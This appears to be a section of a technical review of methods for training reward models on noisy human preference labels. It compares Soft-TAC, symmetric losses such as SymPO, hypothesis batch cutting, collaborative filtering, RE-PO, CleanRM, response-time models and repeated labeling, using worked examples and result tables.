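The TAC runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it is twice the pairwise accuracy, minus one, so a reward function that orders 90% of the pairs correctly has a TAC of 0.8.

The researchers first showed TAC to people tuning a reward by hand, in a study with 11 practitioners. Agents trained on rewards from those who saw TAC landed a simulated spacecraft on its pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for those who didn't. Practitioners who saw TAC still needed 44 rounds of adjustment on average, so the researchers looked for a way to maximize it automatically.

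Gradient descent can't maximize TAC directly, because the count of agreeing pairs doesn't change when the scores move slightly. Soft-TAC replaces the count with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The loss for one label is

1 − tanh(αm),

where a larger α makes the curve steeper. Since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, this equals 2(1 − σ(2αm)), or twice one minus a predicted preference probability. Soft-TAC is therefore mean absolute error with a different scale for the scores. At α = 1, it doubles every gap before computing the probability, so a contradicting label at a gap of −5 pulls about 5,500 times less than under cross-entropy.

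Muslimani and colleagues prove two theorems, both for the limit in which α grows without bound and the curve becomes a step:

- If all labels are correct and some candidate reward orders every pair correctly, the rewards that minimize the loss are exactly those that order every pair correctly.
- If labels flip at a rate that varies from pair to pair but always stays below one half, the best reward is the same as with correct labels. This again requires a candidate reward that orders every pair correctly.

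The second theorem seems more useful than the result for a constant flip rate, because people make more mistakes on close pairs. It can also cover the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, if we count every choice of the worse item as a flip.

The requirement of a perfect candidate comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who show that a symmetric loss tolerates uneven flips if its lowest average value on correct labels is zero. If that value is instead some positive ρ, they prove only that the reward fitted to noisy labels has an average loss on correct labels of at most ρ / (1 − 2ε), where ε is now the highest flip rate of any pair. With a highest rate of 40%, this bound is 5ρ. The zero-loss condition is stricter than it looks because, as Ghosh and colleagues also point out, the sigmoid loss may not reach zero even when the correct labels are perfectly separable. This is why Muslimani and colleagues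 need α to grow without bound.

Suppose a reward model scores stories only by length. The longer story is better in 60% of pairs and the shorter one in 40%, so the best rule is to score longer stories higher. Now suppose labelers flip 30% of the labels when the longer story is better and none when the shorter one is. The recorded labels then favor the longer story only 42% of the time, so the fitted model scores shorter stories higher, even though every pair's flip rate is well below one half. Only 18% of all labels are wrong, and if those flips had been spread evenly across all pairs, the model would still have scored longer stories higher.

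### Results in robotics and racing games

In their experiments, Muslimani and colleagues fixed α at 1, far from the limit their theorems describe. They compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy in four simulated environments, choosing the learning rate and batch size separately for each loss. They trained ten reward models per loss for Lunar Lander and one per annotator for two of the other environments. They then trained agents on these reward models.

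| Task | Labels | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 148 pairs, one person | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, average return | About 9,900 pairs from each of 7 people | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, average return | About 5,700 pairs from each of 6 people | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

Soft-TAC had the higher average each time, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference came closest to significance in Reacher, where a robot arm must touch a target (p = 0.055). Both losses also performed much worse than the built-in reward, so the choice of loss was not the main obstacle.

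The errors in the Reacher and Hopper labels were probably harder to handle than random flips. People rated each clip separately, and the researchers turned about 115 to 160 ratings per person into thousands of pairs, so one mistaken rating could produce many wrong labels involving the same clip.

The largest effect was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers wanted a reward for fast driving and learned the weight of one feature, progress along the track, leaving the rest of the game's reward unchanged. Soft-TAC learned a weight of 7.0 and cross-entropy learned 0.5, compared with 1.0 in the default reward. Across 552 cars, agents trained with Soft-TAC averaged 270.7 seconds for their fastest lap, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default. They also left fewer laps unfinished (1.2 on average, against 11.0 for cross-entropy). These differences were significant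 over six training runs.

A computer labeled all 1,429 pairs from the lap times, always preferring the faster drive, so the experiment did not test wrong labels. The trouble came from pairs that the simple reward could not fit. According to the researchers, those pairs had enough influence under cross-entropy to cancel out the others, but little effect under Soft-TAC. Scaling up the weight learned with cross-entropy might have closed much of the gap, since the agents needed a stronger incentive to make progress relative to the fixed parts of the reward, but the experiment did not test this.

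In races against 19 opponents, the researchers used 118 pairs ranked by how aggressively the car drove. For aggressive driving, Soft-TAC learned an overtaking weight of 2.7, compared with 1.4 for cross-entropy. The Soft-TAC agents left the track more often than the cross-entropy agents but didn't attempt significantly more overtaking. For timid driving, Soft-TAC learned a collision penalty of 2.4, compared with 0.8 for cross-entropy. The Soft-TAC agents drove more cautiously than those trained on the default reward, but the differences from the cross-entropy agents again fell just short of significance.

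A toy example in the same paper illustrates the mechanism with five items that have the values 0 to 4 on a single feature. The reward is w times the feature. Four labels compare neighboring items and correctly favor the higher value, while a fifth wrongly favors 2 over 4. Under Soft-TAC, w rose to about 2.3 in 40 passes over the data, and the wrong label had almost no influence on w by the end. Under cross-entropy, the wrong label continued to influence w, which barely grew.

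Cross-entropy has a finite best fit in this example, at w = 0.53, although the paper presents the example as a failure of cross-entropy. Any positive w ranks all five items correctly. Soft-TAC increases confidence in the ranking but doesn't improve it, so its advantage matters only if the size of the reward matters.

### SymPO and why order can be enough

The same idea works without a separate reward model. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* introduces symmetric preference optimization (SymPO), which keeps DPO's formula for the score gap but replaces the logarithmic loss with the sigmoid or ramp loss. If the learned reward ranks every pair of answers as the true reward does, SymPO guarantees that the trained policy earns more true reward on average than the starting model.

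This follows from the best-policy formula on which DPO is based. If better answers always have higher learned rewards, the formula multiplies their probabilities by larger factors. Probability then moves from worse answers to better ones, and the average true reward rises.

The improvement can still be tiny, even when the learned rewards put the answers in the right order. Suppose a model gives three answers equal probability, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, for an average of 1. With β = 1, learned rewards of 0, 5 and 5.1 raise the average true reward to 1.52, but learned rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 raise it only to 1.007. The guarantee also assumes unlimited labels that cover every pair of answers, and it doesn't apply to a reward that gets some pairs wrong.

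The researchers first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher true reward. They drew 10,000 labels with Bradley–Terry probabilities, flipped some of them, and trained a small network for 100 passes. The table shows how often the network picked the larger digit on new pairs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
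| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

Cross-entropy's accuracy probably fell because the network had time in 100 passes to memorize the wrong labels. The sigmoid and ramp losses probably slowed this by reducing the influence of labels that contradicted the network's predictions. Cross-entropy's lack of symmetry can't explain the fall alone, since flips at a constant rate shrink its gaps without reordering them. At a flip rate of 40%, the gaps are so small that cross-entropy is almost symmetric, with its values for the two possible labels adding up to between 1.39 and 1.43.

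Language models usually train for one pass, and there the advantage was smaller. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then compared its answers with reference answers. The win rates were as follows:

| Loss | Anthropic, no flips | Anthropic, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
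| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Weighted sum of cross-entropy and sigmoid | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss did best on both datasets at the highest flip rate, 40%, and beat even robust DPO, which had the true flip rate. But it was already ahead of DPO when the researchers hadn't flipped any labels. Between no flips and 40%, its win rate fell by 3.7 points on Anthropic's dataset and 2.6 points on UltraFeedback, while DPO's fell by 4.9 and 4.8. So only part of its lead over DPO at 40% comes from tolerating flips. The ten random seeds behind each win rate varied only the answers the model generated, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers trained the model again.

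In the journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim only that SymPO performs as well as or better than existing robust methods when noise is high.

The guarantee holds only if every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped. The first version's example of biased labeling, an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality, doesn't meet this condition. Shuffling the two answers hides their original positions but not which model wrote them, so a reward model can learn the annotator's bias from the answers' style.

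### Order without size

With symmetric losses, the gap between two responses' scores no longer reflects how often people choose one over the other. Suppose people choose A over B three times in four, and let Δ be A's score minus B's. The average sigmoid loss is 0.75 − 0.5σ(Δ), which keeps falling as Δ grows, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at Δ = log 3. The sigmoid loss would still push Δ toward infinity if people chose A only 51% of the time. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* states that these losses preserve the ranking but do not recover the size of the reward.

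As with a flip rate guessed too high, this matters less for best-of-N selection than for training with a penalty on drift. DPO lets the gap grow without limit when a pair's labels are unanimous. That can now happen for any pair where a majority of labels favor one response, although the gradient shrinks as the gap grows and training normally stops long before the gap becomes extreme.

Changing the loss can also change which answer ranks first when people sincerely disagree. In the earlier example of three stories, cross-entropy puts B first, although 55% of people prefer A to both of the others. The sigmoid loss can approach its lowest possible value by agreeing with the majority on every pair, so it puts A first, even though 45% of people rank A last. It treats a large minority the same way as a high flip rate. The unhinged loss, combined with a penalty on the squares of the scores, ranks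 the stories by wins minus losses, so it puts B first, like cross-entropy.

The sigmoid loss tolerates errors tied to a feature no better than cross-entropy does. In the earlier example of longer and shorter stories, the fitted preference reverses after the same number of one-sided flips with either loss. Cross-entropy's estimate of the value of length falls gradually towards zero before it reverses, which might warn a developer. But the best fit under the sigmoid loss stays at total confidence in longer stories until most labels favour shorter stories, then jumps to total confidence in the shorter ones.

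### When the model is wrong and the label is right

The sigmoid loss corrects badly misranked pairs even more weakly than the mixture correction does. In the earlier example, where the model scores A five points too low and 10% of labels are flipped, the average push towards A is 0.893 under cross-entropy, 0.045 under the mixture and 0.005 under the sigmoid loss. Labels on other pairs may still correct the ranking through shared features, but the pair's own labels contribute very little.

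In image classification this weakness shows up as slow training and underfitting. Lemire Paquin and colleagues summarize earlier results in which networks trained with mean absolute error resisted wrong labels much better than those trained with cross-entropy, but often did worse when the labels were clean. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, found that mean absolute error can perform poorly with deep networks and large datasets. They proposed a loss between the two:

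(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. At q = 1 this is mean absolute error, and as q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, a contradicting label at a gap of −5 pulls about 12 times less than under cross-entropy, instead of 150 times less. This compromise gives up exact symmetry. Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead mix mean absolute error with the unhinged loss, which keeps the symmetry and lets the developer choose how quickly the pull fades.

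A symmetric loss doesn't prevent memorization either, because the proof that it tolerates a constant flip rate applies to the average loss over unlimited labels. With one label per pair, a large enough network can bring the sigmoid loss close to zero by fitting the wrong labels too, although small gradients slow this down.

Mean absolute error and cross-entropy performed about equally well in one direct comparison, reported in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026). Müller and Kudenko had a vision language model compare pictures of a robot arm, then trained a reward on its choices for four tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The labels were very poor. On sample images, their accuracy ranged from 48% to 59%, and the vision language model picked the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons.

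Müller and Kudenko suggest that mean absolute error may not have helped because this bias towards the second image differs from random flips. But they showed the images in random order, so always picking the second one would flip each label with probability one half. A simpler explanation is that the labels on two of the four tasks contained almost no information for any loss to recover. Their method also uses the learned reward only as a hint that can't change which policy is best, so mistakes in it do less harm than usual.

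### Voting on reward functions

Another way to tolerate wrong labels is to keep reward functions that contradict only a limited number of them. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the reward functions a network can represent and uses labels to rule some out. Each label counts as one vote for every reward function that agrees with it. The method allows some disagreements because, if a single one were enough to eliminate a function, one wrong label would permanently remove the true reward.

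The method therefore collects labels in batches and allows some disagreement within each. In a batch of ten labels with an allowance of 20%, it keeps any reward function that agrees with at least eight. It never discards the true reward as long as no batch contains more wrong labels than the allowance. This guarantee doesn't require errors to be random or evenly spread, but it does assume that the person has one true reward and, apart from errors, always prefers the item it scores higher.

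The researchers can't list every function a network can represent, so they keep a sample of 16 networks. They train these with a smooth version of the vote count, discard any that fail the exact count, and replace them with slightly altered copies of the survivors. They ask for a label only when the networks disagree enough about a pair. Like the sigmoid loss, the smooth vote limits the influence of any single label, however strongly that label contradicts the model.

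In tests with simulated labels, the method's advantage grew with the error rate. The table shows the average true reward over five runs and includes a baseline modeled on PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from preferences in robotics.

| Task | Baseline, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Baseline, 30% errors | Batch cutting, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
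| Walking | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Humanoid standing up | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

The baseline in this comparison averaged three networks instead of 16, which may account for part of the difference. The paper also prints the baseline's loss without a logarithm. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers trained with that formula, their baseline was not cross-entropy.

Batch cutting still needs an upper limit on the share of errors, though not the exact ε that a correction uses. In the main tests, this allowance equaled the true error rate. On the walking task with 20% errors, an allowance of zero did much worse than 20%, while 30% did about as well. A generous allowance is therefore fairly safe, but it rules out fewer reward functions per batch and so probably requires more labels.

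The limit must also hold in every batch, not just on average. If each label independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten contains more than two wrong labels 32% of the time. A 20% limit would then almost certainly eliminate the true reward within a few dozen batches, although similar reward functions might survive. About one batch in eight would exceed even a 30% limit. The researchers avoided most of this problem by flipping a chosen share of the labels within each batch, but a developer collecting labels from people can't control how many errors each batch contains.

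## Filtering, weighting and repeating labels

Corrected and symmetric losses apply one formula to every label. A developer can instead keep ordinary cross-entropy and drop suspicious labels, give them less weight, or pay people to judge some pairs again. Each approach needs some sign that a label is wrong. The usual sign is that a partly trained reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one.

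Three methods from 2024 already used this sign. *RIME*, by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, is a method for training simulated robots. It keeps the labels that roughly match the reward model's predictions, reverses those that contradict the predictions most strongly and ignores the rest. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues train several reward models on the same data and measure how much the models agree about each label. Iterative data smoothing, by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, keeps all the data but, after each pass, replaces every label with a weighted average of that label and the model's predicted probability. With equal weights, a label of 1 on a pair where the model predicts 0.6 becomes 0.8.

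### Two reward models that screen each other's data

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) first looked at which pairs are hard for a reward model to fit. They trained one on about 17,000 of Anthropic's dialogues for several passes and tracked the loss on each pair. The loss was low and steady on most pairs, stayed high on some, and fluctuated on others, where the predictions remained close to chance. A language model did better when its reward model had been trained on only the half of the pairs with the steadiest loss, rather than on all of them.

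Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models side by side. For each small batch of pairs:

1. Both models score all the items.
2. Each model ranks the pairs by the probability it gives to the recorded winner and keeps the top share. If the developer guesses that 20% of labels are wrong, it keeps 80%.
3. Each model takes an ordinary cross-entropy step on the pairs that the other model kept.

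The method also orders the pairs so that those with the clearest winners come first. It uses two models because a model that picks its own data tends to keep the labels that agree with its mistakes. A version in which each model screened its own pairs did worse.

The table shows pairwise accuracy for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's comparisons.

| Flipped labels | Anthropic test pairs, cross-entropy | Anthropic test pairs, collaborative | RewardBench, cross-entropy | RewardBench, collaborative |
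|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 72.4% | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 74.4% |

With Anthropic's data, the gain on RewardBench is 10 or 11 points whether or not the researchers flipped any labels, so most of it can't come from catching the added flips. The filter may have removed errors that were already in the data, but the easy-first order may also have helped. The results on Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, are better evidence that the filter catches flips, because the gain on RewardBench rose from 2 points without flips to about 9 points with 20% or 40% of labels flipped.

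A filter like this also discards good labels. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the screening model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with the two kinds of error independent. The model then disagrees with 32% of the labels. Half of those labels are flipped, and the other half are correct labels on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Dropping only the strongest disagreements raises the share of discarded labels that are flipped, if the model is right more often when it is confident.

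Filtering also removes some of the ordinary randomness in people's choices, which determines the size of the scores under cross-entropy. If people choose A over B 75 times in 100, with no labels wrong, and the filter drops 20 of the 25 labels for B, A's share rises to 94% and the fitted gap between the scores grows from 1.10 to 2.71.

### Weighting labels by who wrote them

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PO*, keep every label and estimate the probability that it is correct. The method alternates between two steps, a procedure that statisticians call expectation–maximization. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner, and let η be the annotator's reliability, meaning the share of their labels that are correct. The first step computes the chance that the label is right:

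w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The second step trains the model using cross-entropy with a target of w instead of 1, and sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. In practice, the method makes both updates batch by batch and moves each reliability only part of the way towards that average.

Suppose the model gives the recorded winner a 20% chance. If the annotator's reliability is 0.95, w is 0.83, and the label pushes the score gap towards the recorded winner with a strength of 0.83 − 0.20 = 0.63. If the annotator's reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27 and the push is only 0.07. Ordinary cross-entropy would push with a strength of 0.8 in both cases.

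With a single annotator, these pushes are the same as in the mixture correction with ε = 1 − η. RE-PO's contribution is to learn the error rate during training, separately for each annotator if the dataset records who gave each label.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on DPO and three related methods, not on separate reward models. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and measured how often a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to reference answers, adjusting for length. RE-PO raised this win rate by 1.3 to 7.0 points in all eight combinations of model and method, and it beat label smoothing in six of them. Because the training data had no annotator identities, these runs in effect tested the mixture correction with a learned flip rate.

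MultiPref records who wrote each label, and its training data comes from 227 people. RE-PO, using a separate reliability for each person, raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for one model and from 36.7% to 41.1% for the other. The comparison was with plain DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing who wrote each label.

The largest gain also depended on the starting value for reliability. RE-PO improved DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model by 7.0 points when every reliability started at 0.9, but by only 2.4 to 2.9 points when the starting value was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. The researchers used the best setting in their main experiments and measured it on the same benchmark, so 7.0 is probably an overestimate.

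The estimated reliabilities seem accurate when the errors are random. In a separate test with a small model, the researchers flipped a known share of each simulated annotator's labels, and the estimates stayed close to the true values. They also prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's predictions are already perfectly calibrated. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to the wrong labels.

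### A small trusted set

When flip rates vary from item to item, it's impossible to tell flips from preferences using the labels alone. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) resolves this with a small set of trusted labels, which a developer could get from experts or by asking several people. In their experiments, this set made up 5% of the training data.

CleanRM scores single items, not pairs. Each label says whether one answer is good (1) or bad (0), much like the thumbs-up that a chatbot's user might click. A small network reads an answer's representation and predicts two flip rates for it: μ, the chance that people label it bad if it is good, and ν, the chance that they label it good if it is bad. From these rates, the method computes a repaired label,

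(label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

If μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.29 and a label of 0 becomes −0.14. Like the targets of the unbiased correction, these values equal the correct label when averaged over the label noise.

CleanRM finds the flip rates by comparing the repaired labels with the trusted ones using optimal transport, which measures how far apart two collections are by matching their members so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between two answers is larger if their representations or their labels differ. Training adjusts the flip rates to minimize the total mismatch, so that repaired labels resemble the trusted labels of similar answers. The reward model then trains with the unbiased correction, using each item's own rates.

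An earlier method from the same group, SelectiveRM, needs no trusted labels. Pan and colleagues use optimal transport to match the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions for similar answers, but they require matches for only part of the data, such as 80% if they expect 20% of the labels to be wrong. The worst-fitting items stay unmatched and get no weight.

The CleanRM experiments compared both methods on three datasets, where the probability of a flipped label varied from item to item. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that the predictions explain. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

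| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all items | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM with the mixture correction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of CleanRM's advantage comes from the separate flip rates. The unbiased correction beat the mixture correction here, whereas the mixture had done better in earlier comparisons on preferences and images. This may be because this reward model was only a small network on top of a larger one, so it had less capacity to memorize labels. CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error, but other methods had lower mean absolute error on all three datasets.

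Better reward models led to safer language models. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.79 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, when trained with CleanRM, compared with 0.67 without correction. The method needs few trusted labels, since a trusted set of about 3% of the training data gave most of the benefit. Extending it to pairs remains future work.

### How long people take to choose

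People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one item and slowly when the two seem about equal. Response time could therefore show how strong a preference is, which a label of 1 or 0 does not, and software can record it with almost no extra effort.

The standard theory is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence about the two items, and the running total drifts towards the better one at a speed r, the difference in value. The person decides when the total reaches a threshold, a for the first item or −a for the second. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two known results about this process:

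chance of choosing the first item = σ(2ar)

average time = a × tanh(ar) / r.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of Δ = 2ar. The table gives both quantities for a = 1, with each time relative to the time for an evenly matched pair.

| Score gap Δ | Chance that the better item wins | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
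| 6 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As the gap grows from 6 to 8, the choices hardly change, but the average response time falls by a quarter. Response times therefore add the most information where labels are least informative about the size of the gap. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reached the same conclusion for a simpler learning problem.

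Sawarni and colleagues first fit rough scores with cross-entropy, then refine them with a second loss that combines choices and response times. They designed the second loss so that small errors in the rough scores have almost no effect on the result. The method recovered rewards more accurately than cross-entropy in all their tests, including one on pairs of generated images. But they simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model itself, so these tests don't show whether real response times follow that model.

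Response times could also help when people want different things, because they show who cares more, which comparisons alone can't. If half of people prefer A by 3 points and half prefer B by 1, the first group would decide more than twice as fast with a threshold of a = 1. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and times together recover the average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so someone who habitually decides quickly would appear to have strong preferences.

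They tested this on 13,793 real decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The estimate from choices and times pointed in almost the same direction as the average of people's individual preferences, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. But the estimate from choices alone reached about 0.993, so adding times could improve it only slightly.

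The evidence from language models is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that a person's faster choices reflect stronger preferences than the same person's slower ones. Its loss favors larger score gaps for the faster choices. With simulated response times, the method matched ordinary cross-entropy using 61% to 83% of the data. With the real times in MultiPref, it performed poorly, perhaps because those times also included rating several qualities and justifying the choices.

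Agreement between annotators was a better guide to preference strength. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked MultiPref's pairs by how much their four annotators agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, rose by 3.0 points. Unlike response time, agreement requires paying several people to judge each pair.

### What repeated labels buy

Suppose each pair has a right answer and each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three labels is wrong if all three are wrong or exactly two are:

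0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104.

Three times the cost therefore cuts the error rate roughly in half, to 10.4%. Five labels would cut it to 5.8%.

The developer could instead spend the same money on labels for new pairs. Training at a flip rate of ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as training without flips, so a budget of 300 labels has the following value:

| Error rate of one label | Error rate of a majority of three | 300 pairs labeled once are worth | 100 pairs labeled three times are worth |
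|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 192 error-free pairs | 89 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 108 | 63 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 48 | 32 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 12 | 9 |

If new pairs cost nothing to produce, labeling them is better than repeating labels in every row. At a 20% error rate, repeating labels becomes better value when producing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. Language models write new answers cheaply, so pairs probably cost that much only when they need scarce material, such as prompts that an expert has to write. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) likewise found that when examples are cheap and labels expensive, it's better to label many examples once, as long as the workers are good enough. If the workers are much worse, a model has difficulty learning from single labels at all.

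Repetition requires fewer labels if the developer chooses where to use it. Asking for a third label only when the first two disagree gives the same 10.4% error rate with an average of 2.32 labels per pair. The developer can also repeat only the labels that a model flags as suspicious. *ActiveLab* (2023) tested such a strategy on a robot navigation dataset, with plenty of unlabeled examples still available. Allowing repeats gave accuracy at least as high as always labeling new examples, and the advantage grew as the simulated annotators became less reliable. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) also finds targeted checks more effective than random ones, but its analysis assumes that errors are rare and independent, which fits preference labels poorly.

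A majority vote discards information the developer has paid for, namely how many annotators agreed. At a 20% error rate, a unanimous vote from three people is wrong only 1.5% of the time, while a two-to-one vote is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single label. Training on all three labels preserves this difference. In the related task of drawing boxes around objects in images, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that repeated labels were worth their cost only with training methods that used all of them.

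Repeated labeling is more useful for test sets than for training sets, because errors in test labels make good and bad reward models harder to tell apart, and a developer needs far fewer test pairs than training pairs. The repeated labels should come from different people, since one person may make the same mistake every time.

### Mistakes, hard cases and minority views

The main objection to all these methods is that a label can be hard to fit because it is a mistake, because it is a correct judgment on a difficult pair, or because it comes from someone with unusual taste. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the pairs with persistently high loss as "potentially difficult or noisy". If a reward model has learned to favor long answers, a filter would tend to drop correct labels in favor of short ones, which are the labels that could correct the bias.

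RE-PO can go further and reverse a minority's labels. Suppose the model predicts that people choose the longer answer 75% of the time, and one annotator always chooses the shorter one. With a starting reliability of 0.9, the formula gives each of this person's labels a 75% chance of being right, so their reliability falls to 0.75. If the model's predictions stay the same, the next three updates lower it to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Once reliability is below 0.5, the method treats each choice of a short answer as evidence for the long one. On MultiPref, where much of the disagreement seems to reflect taste, RE-PO rated most annotators as reliable and discounted the labels of a minority. The method does not show whether those people were careless or wanted something different.

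Majority voting has a milder version of the same problem. If 30% of people hold a view, it wins only 21.6% of majority votes among three randomly chosen people, whereas training on the individual labels would preserve the 30%.

A trusted set makes the choice of whose view counts explicit, but someone still has to make that choice. The CleanRM paper gives an example of noise in which a user receives two reasonable answers, one offering practical help and the other empathy. It treats the practical answer as the truly preferred one and counts a vote for the empathetic answer as a flip, though many people would call that a difference in values.

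The strongest argument for filtering is that it improves results in practice, even on data without artificially flipped labels. This is a good reason to filter where most people would agree on the answer, as with factual errors or ignored instructions. It is weaker evidence about how filtering affects minority views, because the tests score models against majority labels or a single judge model, and neither would show whether those views had been lost.

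Developers can also look for evidence of carelessness that doesn't depend on the reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because they were incomplete, came from people who had failed attention checks, or showed other abnormal behavior. For the remaining suspicious labels, a developer can ask the same person again and then ask other people. If the person changes their answer, the first label was probably not a firm preference. If they repeat it while others disagree, it is more likely to be a minority view, though the person could still be repeating a mistake.

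## How cross-entropy compares with other ways of fitting a reward

Most methods for filtering, weighting and repeating labels still fit the reward with cross-entropy. A developer can also replace the loss, ask people for more than a single choice, or stop training on pairs. In the 2017 tests by Christiano and colleagues, fitting comparisons worked better than fitting reward totals on simulated robots, but not consistently on Atari games. Later tests mostly involve language models, and in their results cross-entropy ranges from slightly better than the alternatives to much worse.

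### Losses with a different shape

The smallest change keeps the pairs and labels but replaces the loss −log σ(m), where m is again the score gap in favor of the recorded winner. In the table, k is a target gap that the developer chooses, here 1. The last two columns give the score gap between A and B that minimizes the average loss when three in four people choose A, and when everyone does.

| Loss | Formula | Best gap if 75% choose A | Best gap if everyone does |
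|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log σ(m) | 1.10 | no limit |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(m))² log σ(m) | 0.41 | no limit |
| Hinge | max(0, k − m) | 1 | 1 or more |
| Squared gap | (m − k)² | 0.5 | 1 |

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, a type of classifier. It falls to zero once the preferred response's score leads by k. For any majority short of unanimity, the best gap is k, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same gap. Like the symmetric losses, the hinge loss preserves the majority's ranking but not the size of the majority, though it keeps the gaps finite.

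The squared-gap loss is smallest when the winner scores exactly k above the loser. When labels conflict, the best gap is k times the majority's lead, meaning its share of the labels minus the minority's, which is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in the table. Label flips at a constant rate ε multiply every lead by 1 − 2ε, so all the fitted gaps shrink by the same factor. Rescaling the scores can therefore undo the damage, whereas it can't with cross-entropy.

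But the squared-gap loss also penalizes correct rankings with large gaps. If A leads B by 3, training pushes the lead back towards 1, even if A is far better. In the earlier example of four stories with true scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0, this loss ranks the second-best story above the best even without any flips. A true lead of six points produces a fitted gap only 1.3 times as large as a true lead of two does.

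Focal loss comes from image recognition and concentrates training on the pairs that the model predicts incorrectly or with low confidence. At a reward gap of 2, a label that contradicts the model's prediction has about 900 times the loss of one that agrees with it, compared with 17 times under cross-entropy. The sigmoid loss does the opposite. Focal loss should help if hard pairs are informative and hurt if many of them are mislabeled.

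### IPO's finite target

When every label favors the same answer, DPO widens the reward gap between the two answers without limit. Azar and colleagues (2023) attributed this to RLHF's objective under the Bradley–Terry model, where the reward is the log-odds that people prefer an answer. The log-odds go to infinity as the probability approaches 1, so raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% increases the reward more than raising it from 50% to 90%.

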